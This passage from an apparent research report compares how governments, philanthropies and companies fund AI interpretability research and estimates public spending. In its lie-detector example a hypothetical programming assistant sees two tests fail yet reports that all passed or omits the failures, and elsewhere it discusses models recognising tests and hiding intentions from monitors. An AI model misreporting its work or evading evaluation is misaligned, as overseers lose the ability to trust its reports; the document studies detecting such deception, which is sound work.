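The second list also reflects a change in federal vocabulary. Since Executive Order 14434, federal pages have replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". US CAISI now appears on the forum's website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NASA has announced fellowships for doctoral students with skills in "super intelligence (SI)" and in science or engineering. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for systems far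 more capable than people, but NASA seems to mean AI in general.

Agencies have not applied the new wording everywhere, and the Department of War kept the name AI Forge in its October announcement. The change makes it even harder to add up public spending with keyword searches, because a search of federal awards for "artificial intelligence" could now miss relevant projects, and a search for "super intelligence" could bring up ordinary machine learning.

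### CLARA and systems that are explainable by design

Most of AI Forge's interpretability challenges start with an AI system that people find hard to understand. CLARA, another DARPA programme of 2026, aims to build systems whose reasoning people can follow from the start. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, DARPA's reasoning is that the armed forces need strong evidence that a system will work before they adopt it, and machine learning provides weak evidence because it is difficult to explain.

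CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit rules. For example, a system planning a convoy's route might use a neural network to estimate from a photograph that a bridge has a 10% chance of being damaged. If a rule forbids vehicles over 20 tonnes from crossing when that chance is above 5%, the system would choose another route. It can show the operator the rule and the estimate, so the operator can check the reasoning without knowing anything about the network's activations.

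The 10% estimate still comes from a neural network, though, and the rule can't explain how the network arrived at it. CLARA seems to aim for closer integration than in this example, with learned components that are themselves in a form software can reason about. It has two technical areas, one for methods of building such systems and the other for a software library for combining their parts.

DARPA accepts that earlier attempts give only preliminary reason for hope, because they work on a limited range of problems and can need too much computation. The number of possible situations doubles with each extra yes-or-no fact a system has to consider. With 30 facts there are just over a billion combinations, and with 40 more than a trillion. Good reasoning software can usually rule out most of these without checking each one, but not always.

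CLARA would mostly not count as interpretability under the Alignment Project rule, for the same reason as LawZero's new design. It might reduce the need for interpretability in tasks such as route planning, where people can write down most of the rules that matter. But a general-purpose language model gets requests that nobody has written rules for, so DARPA would still need other ways to find out why it gave a particular answer.

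## What do other governments fund?

Outside the United States and Britain, the clearest public support for research on model internals comes from science councils, which choose projects through open competition. Canada, Australia and Singapore have set up AI safety institutes, but these mostly support other work, such as testing models and studying AI's effects on society. China runs a national programme on "explainable" AI that also pays for research on fusion reactors and aerospace engines.

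### Two European grants

The European Research Council (ERC) funds basic research for the European Union. Researchers in any field propose projects on topics they choose, and other scientists judge the proposals.

One of its grants gave Fosca Giannotti, a computer scientist in Pisa, €2.5 million over five years for a project called XAI, according to KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*. The project began in October 2019, and its last reporting period ended in September 2025, a year later than planned. Giannotti's proposal, listed in the EU's research project database CORDIS as *Justifying AI decision making*, describes a wealthy friend whose bank offered him surprisingly little credit. Nobody at the bank could explain why until a long investigation found that an algorithm had marked him down because his house's previous owner had bad credit. Giannotti wanted to give people in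 his position a real explanation, which EU data protection law arguably entitles them to.

The project's best-known result is a method called LORE, which CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making* describes. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns €24,000 a year and has debts of €9,000. LORE explains the refusal in four steps:

1. It invents many similar applicants, varying their details so that some fall on each side of the line between approval and refusal.
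2. It runs the bank's model on each invented applicant and records the decision.
3. It fits a small decision tree to those decisions.
4. It reads two kinds of rule from the tree. One explains the refusal ("income below €25,000 and debts above €8,000"), and the other gives a change that would reverse it ("debts below €8,000").

The bank's model may be complicated overall, but a simple rule can often approximate it well near a single case. LORE needs only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights or activations, so it doesn't count as interpretability under the criterion applied to the Alignment Project. LORE also can't show that the model reached its decision by anything like the rule in the tree.

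Giannotti's team tested explanations on more than 200 health professionals. In this type of experiment, participants make a judgment, see the AI's advice and can then change their answer, so researchers can measure how much they trusted the advice. The project also produced about 150 publications and 14 doctoral theses. A further EU grant is funding work to turn one of its later methods, ILLUME, into a tool with a simpler interface.

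Yonatan Belinkov's ERC project, Control-LM, does study model internals. Belinkov works at the Technion in Israel, which takes part in the EU's research programme. He won the grant in 2024, when the ERC awarded €780 million to 494 early-career researchers, 11% of applicants (Technion, 2024). The average grant was just under €1.6 million. The usual maximum for this type of grant is €1.5 million, according to *Serena Villata awarded ERC Consolidator Grant 2025* (3IA Côte d'Azur, 2025), so Control-LM is probably worth about €1.5 million.

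CORDIS's *Interpreting and controlling large language models* describes Belinkov's plan to find out how language models store and recall information, so that researchers can correct that information. He then plans to study how models reason and how training produces these mechanisms, and finally to develop a standard benchmark for mechanistic interpretability.

A version of that benchmark already exists. *MIB* (2025) lets researchers compare methods directly, and its results support the use of attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a model contributes to an answer. Testing every part by activation patching is slow for a large model, so researchers often estimate the effect of each swap instead:

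effect ≈ (a′ − a) · g

Here *a* is the original activation, *a′* is its replacement, and *g* is the gradient, which measures how strongly the answer depends on that activation. Researchers can calculate this for every part of the model at once.

The benchmark results were less encouraging for sparse autoencoders, the tools that break activations down into features. The results cast doubt on how useful these tools are for finding variables that researchers already know about, such as whether a model has to carry a one in an addition problem. But researchers also use sparse autoencoders to find things they weren't looking for, and a test based on known variables can't measure how well the tools do that.

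The benchmark's acknowledgements list the ERC alongside Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Google, Apple and a fellowship from Switzerland's defence procurement agency, among others. Open Philanthropy supported Belinkov before the ERC did. Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023) describes a grant to him and David Bau to trace and control the knowledge inside language models. The two funders paid for closely related work, but only Open Philanthropy had chosen the field because of concerns about AI.

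### A Dutch consortium with company partners

InDeep brings together researchers from five Dutch universities to study models of text, speech and music. It says it received €2 million from the 2019 round of the Dutch Research Council's National Research Agenda programme, while the University of Groningen reports the figure as €1.9 million. The whole round totalled more than €93 million, including €12 million from the winners' partners. InDeep's partners include the telecoms company KPN, the consultancy Deloitte and the music service Chordify.

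The consortium studies which interpretability techniques are useful in practice for two kinds of task. In "justification" tasks, the techniques should give users meaningful feedback, for instance when a model searches legal or medical documents. In "augmentation" tasks, they should help people improve a model with knowledge from outside deep learning. The company partners presumably care about both, since they have to sell or use the results.

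Some of the InDeep consortium's research is less commercial, such as a study by de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2025) of what speech models learn about Dutch from recordings. The consortium was still active in December 2025, when it taught a course on interpreting language models at Deloitte's Amsterdam office. It works on both model internals and explanations for users, so only part of the €2 million should count as interpretability spending. The consortium doesn't publish a split.

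### Canada's safety grants

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has two research streams. The government directs one, and outside researchers propose projects for the other, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. CIFAR runs the second stream with C$27 million from the government. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025.

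Ten of CIFAR's first AI safety Catalyst Grants were worth C$100,000 each for one year. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes projects on subjects including foreign disinformation, self-driving chemistry laboratories and AI-assisted programming. Only Yoshua Bengio's project looks like interpretability research. He plans to use generative flow networks to explain what language models generate, with the eventual aim of monitoring AI agents.

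A generative flow network learns to produce each candidate *x* with a probability proportional to its score, R(x):

P(x) = R(x) / (sum of the scores of all candidates)

If three possible explanations score 6, 3 and 1, the network should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With many other training methods, it would produce only the first. That matters for a safety monitor, because a less likely explanation might be the dangerous one. It is unclear whether Bengio's explanations would come from the model's activations or only from its text, so his project may not meet the rule either.

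For the next round, CIFAR (2025) invited projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities, and offered up to C$70,000 a year for two years. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes the eight winners, which include studies of Indigenous control over data, chatbots' influence on voters and the certification of AI for professional work. None appears to examine a model's internals. Across the two rounds, at most one of the 18 grants, worth C$100,000 out of about C$2 million, went to interpretability.

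That seems to be deliberate. The programme's directors said in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) that they would start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI might threaten human survival. Misinformation and bias are easier than deception to study from a model's behaviour, so interpretability is less central to their plans. One of the programme's main results so far, a Vector Institute study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models, fits those priorities.

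### Australia and Singapore

AAP, the national news agency, reported that Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million for the financial year then under way. The institute lists three research interests: how advanced systems behave in complex settings or alongside other AI systems, how risks change as people use them, and how to improve testing. It has contributed to international tests of whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud and cyberattacks.

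That list does not include interpretability, although the institute could still fund some interpretability research. Weatherall (2026) reports in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* that the institute is working on alignment with CSIRO, the national science agency, and on risks from groups of agents with the Gradient Institute. The alignment work might involve model internals.

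Singapore's AI safety institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre has a S$50 million government grant that started in October 2022, and it also works on subjects such as verifying digital identities. In 2023 it invited proposals for projects of up to S$2 million over three years, and applicants had to show a benefit to "digital trust", which covers much more than AI. The safety institute's interests are testing, safe model design, checking the origin and reliability of content, and governance. An interpretability project could fit under safe model design, but the institute doesn't mention the field by name.

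Weatherall puts the Singapore institute's budget at around A$11 million a year. The centre's S$50 million, spread over five years, would come to about the same amount each year, so Weatherall's figure may include money for the centre's work on subjects other than AI safety.

### China's "explainable" AI programme

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) has a major research programme on explainable and generalizable AI. According to its 2022 guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, the programme aimed to stop deep learning from being a "black box". The Chinese word in the title can mean "explainable" or "interpretable", according to a translator's note in NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), so the programme's name doesn't show whether it funds research on explainability or interpretability.

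For 2025, the foundation planned about 15 small projects at 400,000 yuan each, six larger ones at 3 million, and three at 8 to 12 million. That comes to between 48 and 60 million yuan, or roughly $7 million to $8 million, before indirect costs. For 2026, the foundation planned only nine projects, worth 22 to 30 million yuan in total, according to *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026).

Some of this money is for basic questions about neural networks. The 2025 topics included how language models reason in several steps, how they learn from examples in a prompt, and "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right after much more training. In 2026, one project of 3 to 5 million yuan was to study why networks sometimes favour memorising over reasoning, and why their errors occasionally jump during training. The researchers had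 to check their findings on models with at least a billion weights.

Research on training can explain how a network acquired an ability without identifying which parts of the network produce it. Some of these projects would probably meet the Alignment Project rule, and others would be closer to mathematical theory. Most of the other 2026 topics are applications, including designing stellarators (a type of fusion reactor), training a medical model on tissue samples from 500,000 patients, and using AI to design aerospace engines, with at least three working prototypes. A researcher could justify calling many of these "explainable" because the models have to obey known laws of physics, but that wouldn't explain why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

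Interpretability funding is even harder to separate out in the budgets of China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The ministry's *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022), the guide to a national AI programme, lists 472 million yuan in planned funding for 16 research tasks, but no separate sum for interpretability. These documents also describe planned spending, and don't identify the winning teams or their results. They don't support even a rough estimate of how much the Chinese government spends on interpretability.

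### Science councils and safety institutes compared

These cases suggest that science councils fund interpretability as ordinary science, while the newer institutes fund it as safety work. We test this idea in the table.

| Funding | How the funder presents it | Research on model internals |
|---|---|---|
| ERC, XAI | Basic research on any topic | No, at least for LORE |
| ERC, Control-LM | Basic research on any topic | Yes |
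| Dutch Research Council, InDeep | National research agenda | Partly |
| NSFC programme | Explainable and generalizable AI | A minority of topics |
| CIFAR, first 18 project grants | AI safety | At most one grant |
| Australia's institute | AI safety | Not a listed interest |
| Singapore's institute | AI safety and digital trust | Not a listed interest |

The European and Dutch grants fit the description of science councils fairly well. Belinkov promised "safe" control of language models, but the ERC didn't require him to, and the same competition would have considered a proposal about how models process grammar. China is a partial exception, because the NSFC sets detailed topics. Another of its calls, *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024), explicitly included AI safety and governance.

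Government AI safety institutes present their research as safety work, but of those covered here, only Britain's has a substantial list of interpretability questions. Canada and Australia support some of that research as partners in the Alignment Project, but at home their institutes have mostly chosen other subjects. A new AI safety institute therefore doesn't necessarily mean much new money for interpretability.

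A search for "AI safety" would therefore include CIFAR's study of chatbots and voters but could easily miss InDeep. More technical terms can mislead too. Giannotti's proposal mentions "mechanistic" models, meaning models of the physical processes that generate data. One of CIFAR's 2026 grants, for research on "deceptive alignment", funds a study of whether a chatbot's displays of empathy lead people to trust its medical advice too much. The term usually refers to an AI system that hides its real aims.

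Even a correctly identified grant can appear twice. The ERC names Giannotti as XAI's leader, but the University of Pisa lists the grant under her colleague Dino Pedreschi. The university received €1.02 million of the €2.5 million, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, a copy of the EU's funding data. Adding up universities' announcements could count the full sum once for each partner. Control-LM could count towards either the EU or Israel, depending on whether grants are grouped by funder or by location.

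The safety institutes' grants are easier to find than grants like Control-LM, because each institute publicises a short list of winners. Control-LM was one of 494 awards in an ERC round that covered every field of research. Finding similar grants would require reading project descriptions in many science councils' databases.

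## How do governments' priorities differ from those of philanthropies and companies?

The funders differ most over who will use the explanations. DARPA wants tools for people who operate AI systems on military missions, while UK AISI and the philanthropic funders mostly want tools for researchers who check whether a model is safe. Their fears are more alike, because all worry to some extent about models that deceive people or pursue goals of their own.

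### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for research on technical AI safety, is the most detailed philanthropic document to compare with the government programmes. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend roughly $40 million on the call over five months. It listed 21 research areas and starred its favourites.

Open Philanthropy's main worry was misalignment, the possibility that AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. It described two stages of the problem. In the first, AI agents do most office work about as well as people, and an agent that has accidentally acquired its own goals is well placed to act on them. In the second, AI systems are far more capable than people, so safety methods that rely on humans noticing tricks no longer work. For the second stage, Open Philanthropy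 wanted research that would let people predict how a model will behave in new situations, possibly by understanding its internal structure or by developing a mathematical theory of how models behave.

Seven of the 21 areas came under the heading of "model transparency". Five of these would generally count as interpretability under the rule applied to the Alignment Project:

- practical uses of "white-box" methods, which draw on a model's internals
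- monitoring a model's activations while it runs
- finding the features that a model represents
- studying toy models, which are small networks that imitate one aspect of a large one
- benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods.

The other two areas were about making models that reason more in ordinary language, which is closer to LawZero's project. Some research on internals also appeared under other headings. For example, Open Philanthropy starred methods that use a model's activations to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to turn up in ordinary testing.

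Within the transparency group, only the practical uses of white-box methods had a star. Open Philanthropy observed that researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat "black-box" methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Its guide to the research areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), therefore required applicants to compare the strongest interpretability and black-box methods. The guide mentions a study by Durmus and colleagues in which steering a model's features reduced bias no better than careful prompting.

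Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published another open call for technical safety research since then, but MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists drafting part of "a future RFP" among the tasks for trainees who work with the funder. The closest later equivalent, Schmidt Sciences' 2026 interpretability call, is much narrower. Schmidt Sciences described it as a pilot that could lead to a significantly larger investment if the results were good. It has also invited proposals for a broader programme on trustworthy AI, whose first aim is to explain and forecast misalignment in the most advanced models.

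### The four calls compared

The table compares these two philanthropic calls with AI Forge and the Alignment Project. The entries on users and failures describe each funder's main emphasis, but all four would consider some projects outside it.

| | AI Forge | Alignment Project | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will use the explanation? | Military and intelligence personnel | Safety researchers and testers | Safety researchers and developers | People monitoring models, and some ordinary users |
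| Which failure is feared? | A system that fails on a mission for reasons nobody can trace | A system that acts harmfully outside human control | A system that pursues goals nobody gave it | A model that knowingly misleads people |
| Must projects use model internals? | Depends on the challenge | No | Depends on the research area | In practice, yes |
| How long do projects last? | 12 months | No fixed length | Typically 6 months to 2 years | 1 to 3 years |
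| Who may apply? | US universities and military academies | Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country | Academics, students, nonprofits and new organisations | Researchers, universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in any country |

DARPA now wants explanations for "specific user roles" and tests based on realistic missions. Its earlier XAI programme also built explanations for people who had to act on a system's output. Among the other funders, Schmidt Sciences comes closest, since it would pay for a dashboard that shows users how truthful a model is being, but only as an application of research on deception.

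An AI Forge team has only a year, so trying an idea that might not work would be a considerable risk. Schmidt Sciences also expects interim and final reports, but it describes its meetings with researchers as "not evaluative". It is interested in some negative results too, such as evidence that ordinary training consistently improves a model's honesty more than interpretability methods do.

Funders also differ in who may apply. According to GovSignals, national laboratories can't take part in an AI Forge project even as partners, while Schmidt Sciences invites them to apply. UK AISI accepted applications from companies, subject to extra terms, and offered the possibility of venture capital from its private partners. Open Philanthropy encouraged graduate students to apply, for instance to pay for more computing. Its first stage required only a 300-word summary, while AI Forge requires a five-page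 abstract with a signed endorsement from the university.

Both philanthropic funders limit overheads, which pay for a university's buildings and administration, to 10%. At that rate, a $1 million budget leaves about $909,000 for research, compared with about $667,000 if the university adds 50%. The university has to cover any overheads above the limit from other sources.

The defence programme is more open about publication than one might expect. Its projects must be fundamental research, and in its general terms for such work, DARPA does not anticipate "publication restrictions of any kind". GovSignals encourages teams to use the Apache 2.0 licence. The other three calls do not specify a licence, so any requirement would presumably be in the individual grant agreements.

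### What the companies are trying to do

Companies employ the researchers who do most of their interpretability work, so they don't need to hold a funding competition for it. To learn a company's aims, one has to read what those researchers and their managers write.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks towards more practical work. The team now prefers to start with a "proxy task", a problem that researchers can test on today's models and that stands in for a future safety problem. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and inventing something more complicated only if those fail. The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but recommends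 setting a time limit and then checking the findings on a proxy task.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example from Anthropic in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He said that when Anthropic's researchers studied whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested, simple steering worked better than complex methods. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple, boring and actually work.

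Anthropic's stated goal is more ambitious. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That requires a method that finds faults nobody has thought to look for, whereas a proxy task tests for a fault researchers have already chosen. Even so, both companies want to use interpretability to check their own models, and neither emphasizes operators in the field as DARPA does.

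Researchers at the two companies also share much of their scientific agenda with outsiders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the field's unsolved problems, and the team behind it included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, nonprofits and universities. Jack Lindsey, who worked on Anthropic's Dallas experiment, was on the team. Companies, philanthropies and governments therefore do not fund entirely separate groups of scientists with separate ideas.

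### How would each funder judge a lie detector?

An example shows how these priorities work in practice. Suppose a team at an American university wants to build a probe that detects when a model asserts something it represents internally as false. The project leader is an American citizen, the model has open weights, and the team wants $900,000 for one year, which is within the usual limits of all four calls.

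The team plans to test the probe on a programming assistant. The assistant runs some software tests, sees two fail, and then writes "All the tests passed" in its report. The probe reads the assistant's activations as it writes that sentence and estimates only a 4% chance that the assistant represents the claim as true, so it raises an alarm. If the assistant had misread the results and represented the claim as true, the probe should not raise an alarm, because the false sentence would be an honest mistake.

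This proposal would closely fit Schmidt Sciences' definition of deception, which is a conflict between a model's words or actions and "what it internally represents to be true". It would be harder to meet the requirement that the tool "outperform baselines that do not rely on access to weights". The obvious baseline is a second AI model that reads the assistant's report and the test results and decides whether the assistant lied. Detecting the lie should be fairly easy in this example because the failed tests are in the record. The team would have a stronger case if it chose lies that are hard to detect from text.

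The foundation would also want to know what the probe misses. Its list of deceptive behaviours includes deliberately leaving out relevant information. If the assistant writes "48 tests passed" and doesn't mention the two that failed, the statement is true, so a probe for false statements would probably miss the omission.

Open Philanthropy would have liked the proposal too. In its guide, it encouraged research on probes that track truth and falsehood, and suggested that an accurate "lie detector for LLMs" (large language models) could expose many other kinds of bad behaviour. It preferred probes that monitor what a model is about to write, as this one does, to probes that only judge sentences a person has given the model.

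Open Philanthropy also demanded "strong baselines", but it explained that a probe could be useful even if it did worse than the baseline. Suppose the text-reading model catches 70 of 100 lies and the probe catches 60. If 15 of those 60 are lies that the text-reading model missed, using both would catch 85. The team would have to check that the combination didn't raise many more false alarms. Open Philanthropy also wanted probes that work in unfamiliar situations, so the team might train its probe on lies about software and test it on lies told in a negotiation game.

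UK AISI's invitation to work on lie detection covers this project, but testing one probe on one model would answer few of the institute's questions. In *Interpretability*, UK AISI asks, "Do lie detection techniques scale well from weaker to more capable models?" The team could address this by repeating the experiment on small and large models from the same family and checking whether the probe gets better or worse as the models improve. The institute also wants to know whether several detectors together can beat one probe, and whether more sophisticated kinds of deception are easier or harder to detect from a model's internals. A proposal to the Alignment Project would therefore need to explain why the method is likely to work on future models.

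AI Forge would require the biggest changes. The best match among the programme's first five interpretability challenges is the one on causes, where DARPA wants to know "which internal mechanisms cause a decision". A probe doesn't establish that, because the pattern of activity it finds may accompany lies without helping to produce them. The team would have to add an experiment that changes the pattern and checks whether the assistant then reports the two failures. The team couldn't use the probe at all for the challenge on failures that develop over many steps, because DARPA wants methods there that work "without access to model internals".

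The team would also have to show that the probe helps an operator. A technician might, for example, rely on the assistant's reports about helicopter software. If the assistant makes 1,000 claims, 10 of which are lies, the probe might catch 8 of the lies but also raise false alarms for 5% of the other 990 claims, or about 50. Only about one in seven of the 58 alarms would be genuine, and the technician might soon start ignoring them. The same probe could satisfy a safety researcher who only wants to know whether the assistant ever lies, because the researcher could investigate all 58.

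All four funders could therefore support the same basic experiment, but they would ask for different tests of it. Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy would want a comparison with methods that read only text, UK AISI would want evidence about more capable models, and DARPA would want a causal test and a trial with operators. If the team were in Pisa or Haifa, it could not lead an AI Forge project.

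The four tests don't conflict, and a probe that passed all of them would be much more convincing than one that passed any single test. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that good lie detection would let developers find and correct alignment failures one at a time, whereas without it they might get no second chance. But it concludes that "the research is not there yet".

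### Where the funders overlap

UK AISI is a government institute, but its concerns are very close to those of the philanthropic funders. Its alignment team concentrates on AI systems that act on their own, outside human control, in ways that "could lead to egregious harm", a description that would also fit Open Philanthropy's call. Both funders refer applicants to some of the same research, including Arditi and colleagues' work on why models refuse requests and Mack and Turner's method for drawing out a model's hidden behaviours.

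UK AISI takes some of its ideas directly from companies and nonprofits. It suggests that applicants look at research lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit whose chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is one of the expert advisers to UK AISI's fund. The institute shares these organisations' view of the risks, and its preference for underrated topics is mainly a difference of emphasis.

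Even DARPA's concerns overlap with those of philanthropies more than its language about missions suggests. In the part of AI Forge on control, DARPA asks researchers to assume that an AI agent may be untrustworthy because its "learned goals diverge from operator intent", which is a military description of misalignment. DARPA also wants tests for deception, and safeguards in case an AI system doing scientific research "exhibits rogue behavior".

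All three kinds of funder are concerned that models may recognise when they are being tested. DARPA worries that capable agents will learn to do this and exploit the test. UK AISI is paying the team in Tübingen to study the same problem, Anthropic has studied it in Claude, and Open Philanthropy warned that a model might behave well until it was sure it wasn't being tested. DARPA's *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* also appeared on LessWrong, a website where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, so the agency's programme is reaching at least some of the people philanthropies fund.

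Some public and philanthropic funders work together. Schmidt Sciences is running a lie detection contest with NDIF, an NSF-funded service, and Cadenza Labs, a research group. One set of teams creates examples of models lying, and the other tries to detect the lies. According to Cadenza Labs, the organisers want to find out how much more investigators can learn with access to a model's internals than from its text alone. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, and judge its beliefs by whether it gives consistent answers in other contexts. The teams that create the examples each receive $10,000 and up to $2,000 in computing, and can earn another $15,000 if they deliver an agreed dataset. Schmidt Sciences says the contest is blinded, so the detecting teams must find deceptive behaviour without being told about it beforehand.

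Governments disagree with each other about priorities at least as much as they disagree with philanthropies. A science council such as the ERC could fund the lie detector because it might reveal how language models represent truth, even if nobody could use it to detect lies. Canada's programme directors have put misinformation and other established risks first, so they might prefer a study of whether chatbots mislead voters.

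Through NDIF, the NSF lets researchers study almost anything they like about an open-weight model. As co-leader of AI Forge, however, it has described a "critical need" to connect commercial AI with national security requirements. A researcher could use NDIF to investigate how a model processes grammar but would struggle to justify the same project under AI Forge. Government priorities therefore vary by agency and programme, so treating them as a single category is not very useful.

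### Do defence priorities narrow the field?

Defence funding could narrow interpretability research by rewarding only the questions that matter to military users. AI Forge's challenges offer few opportunities to a researcher who wants to understand how networks learn but can't name an operator who would benefit. Its one-year limit and citizenship rules further restrict which projects it can fund and who can lead them. If defence agencies became the main funders, ambitious researchers might change their interests to match.

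A similar argument arose over Google DeepMind's change of direction, which was unrelated to defence. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter, who admitted to being provocative, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain the benefits of their theories before inventing them. The commenter also criticised plans that consider only what might work within ten years, while AI Forge gives its teams one year.

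The government's aims may also conflict with openness. In the announcement that The St Kitts Nevis Observer republished, Emil Michael, who is in charge of research at the Department of War, promised to protect taxpayer-funded research from "foreign exploitation". But if AI Forge teams release their software under a permissive licence, foreign companies and governments can use it as freely as American ones. The programme's current rules favour openness. Researchers who depend on those rules have reason to worry that the department might tighten them if a project produced something of real military value.

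The best reply is that meeting operators' needs involves tests that interpretability researchers have often avoided. A researcher can publish an interesting account of a network's features without showing that it helps anyone do anything. Helping the technician with 58 alarms is a much harder test. DARPA's earlier experience with the XAI programme supports this argument. Users liked explanations that did not always improve their performance, and the agency discovered this only because it measured both users' opinions and their performance.

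Some philanthropies and companies also demand practical results, as the military does. Open Philanthropy insisted on comparisons with black-box methods, and Google DeepMind's team voluntarily adopted proxy tasks. The Schmidt Sciences call is narrower than AI Forge in some respects. The foundation excludes projects on scientific discovery, on auditing AI systems in general and on predicting how a model will behave in new situations, unless they also deal with deception. AI Forge's first list of challenges allowed all three.

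However, operators can test a tool only on the systems they have and the failures they know about. A technician can report that a probe raises too many false alarms today, but can't say whether it would catch a future model that had learned to hide its intentions. UK AISI and Open Philanthropy both worry about such models, so they ask whether methods will still work as AI improves. A field that depended on AI Forge alone would probably neglect this question and most research that has no obvious use yet.

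At present, researchers can take such ideas to science councils, philanthropic funders or, for experiments on large open models, NDIF. How much defence money narrows research therefore depends on whether those alternatives remain available. A $40 million programme with demanding tests is useful alongside them, but would serve the field poorly if it replaced them.

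## How much public money reaches interpretability, and how dependable is it?

The American and European programmes with published budgets provide roughly $4 million a year for research on model internals, or about $9 million if explainability in general is included. Both figures depend on several assumptions and leave out most ordinary university grants, so the true totals are probably higher. In the United States, this funding has become less dependable since 2025 because the NSF has cancelled existing grants and made far fewer new ones.

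### Adding up the awards

A four-year award shouldn't count in full in the year a government announces it. The calculation for each award is therefore:

annual interpretability spending = (total award ÷ length in years) × share spent on interpretability

The narrow count uses the rule applied to the Alignment Project, so it includes only research that examines or alters a model's weights or activations. Most of this research is mechanistic interpretability or closely related work, such as probing. The wide count adds explanations for users and anything else a funder calls interpretability.

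NDIF is the simplest case. Its funding is $9 million over four years, or $2.25 million a year, and nearly all of it supports experiments on model internals.

AI Forge's annual funding is harder to estimate because its $40 million has no stated period. Four years is plausible and would give $10 million a year. The share for interpretability is also an estimate, based on an even split between research areas rather than a budget line. With the programme's three original areas, interpretability would get about $13 million in total, or $3.3 million a year. GovSignals now lists four areas, which would reduce this to $10 million in total, or $2.5 million a year.

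The wide count uses the higher figure for AI Forge. The narrow count uses two-fifths of the lower figure, or $1 million a year. Of DARPA's first five interpretability challenges, one nearly always requires access to a model's internals and two others might, so the narrow count includes the first in full and the other two as half each.

UK AISI awarded £27 million through the Alignment Project. Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution leaves £21.4 million, or about $28.7 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. This overstates the public share because other private partners contributed unknown amounts. If the grants last two years on average, that is $14.3 million a year.

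Only one of the 60 projects is confirmed as research on model internals. At the average grant size of about £450,000, it adds $0.3 million a year to the narrow count. The wide count assumes that a fifth of the money goes to interpretability or explainability, a guess that is probably too high.

The calculation assumes that the two European grants each run for five years and that one euro is worth $1.15. It counts half of InDeep's work as research on model internals.

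| Programme | Total used | Assumed length | Narrow count, per year | Wide count, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | $9 million | 4 years (actual) | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |
| AI Forge | $40 million | 4 years | $1.0 million | $3.3 million |
| Alignment Project | £21.4 million | 2 years | $0.3 million | $2.9 million |
| ERC, Control-LM | €1.5 million | 5 years | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
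| Dutch Research Council, InDeep | €2 million | 5 years | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | | | about $4 million | about $9 million |

NDIF, a single award that ends in April 2028, makes up more than half of the narrow count. AI Forge has the largest effect on the wide count. If DARPA spent the programme's full $40 million in one year, the wide count would rise to about $19 million. If the programme had not yet paid any teams, the narrow count would fall to about $3 million and the wide count to about $6 million.

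### The grants missing from the total

The biggest omission is the NSF's ordinary research grants. *Super Intelligence*, the NSF's overview of its AI work, puts the total at over $700 million a year, covering basic AI research, the use of AI in other sciences and studies of AI's effects on society. Each 1% spent on research on model internals would add $7 million to the narrow count, more than all five programmes in the table combined.

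Keyword searches are too unreliable to supply that percentage. A better method would be to draw a random sample of the NSF's AI grants and read the project descriptions, but a small sample would give only a rough estimate. If 4 of 200 sampled grants funded work on model internals, the best estimate would be 2%, or $14 million a year. The true share could plausibly be anything from about 0.5% to 5%, which would mean between $4 million and $35 million if the grants were of similar size. A precise answer would require reading thousands of descriptions.

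The total also leaves out the salaries of researchers at UK AISI and US CAISI, because neither institute publishes a figure for interpretability. It excludes ARIA's Safeguarded AI, DARPA's CLARA and China's programmes because interpretability's share of each is small or unknown.

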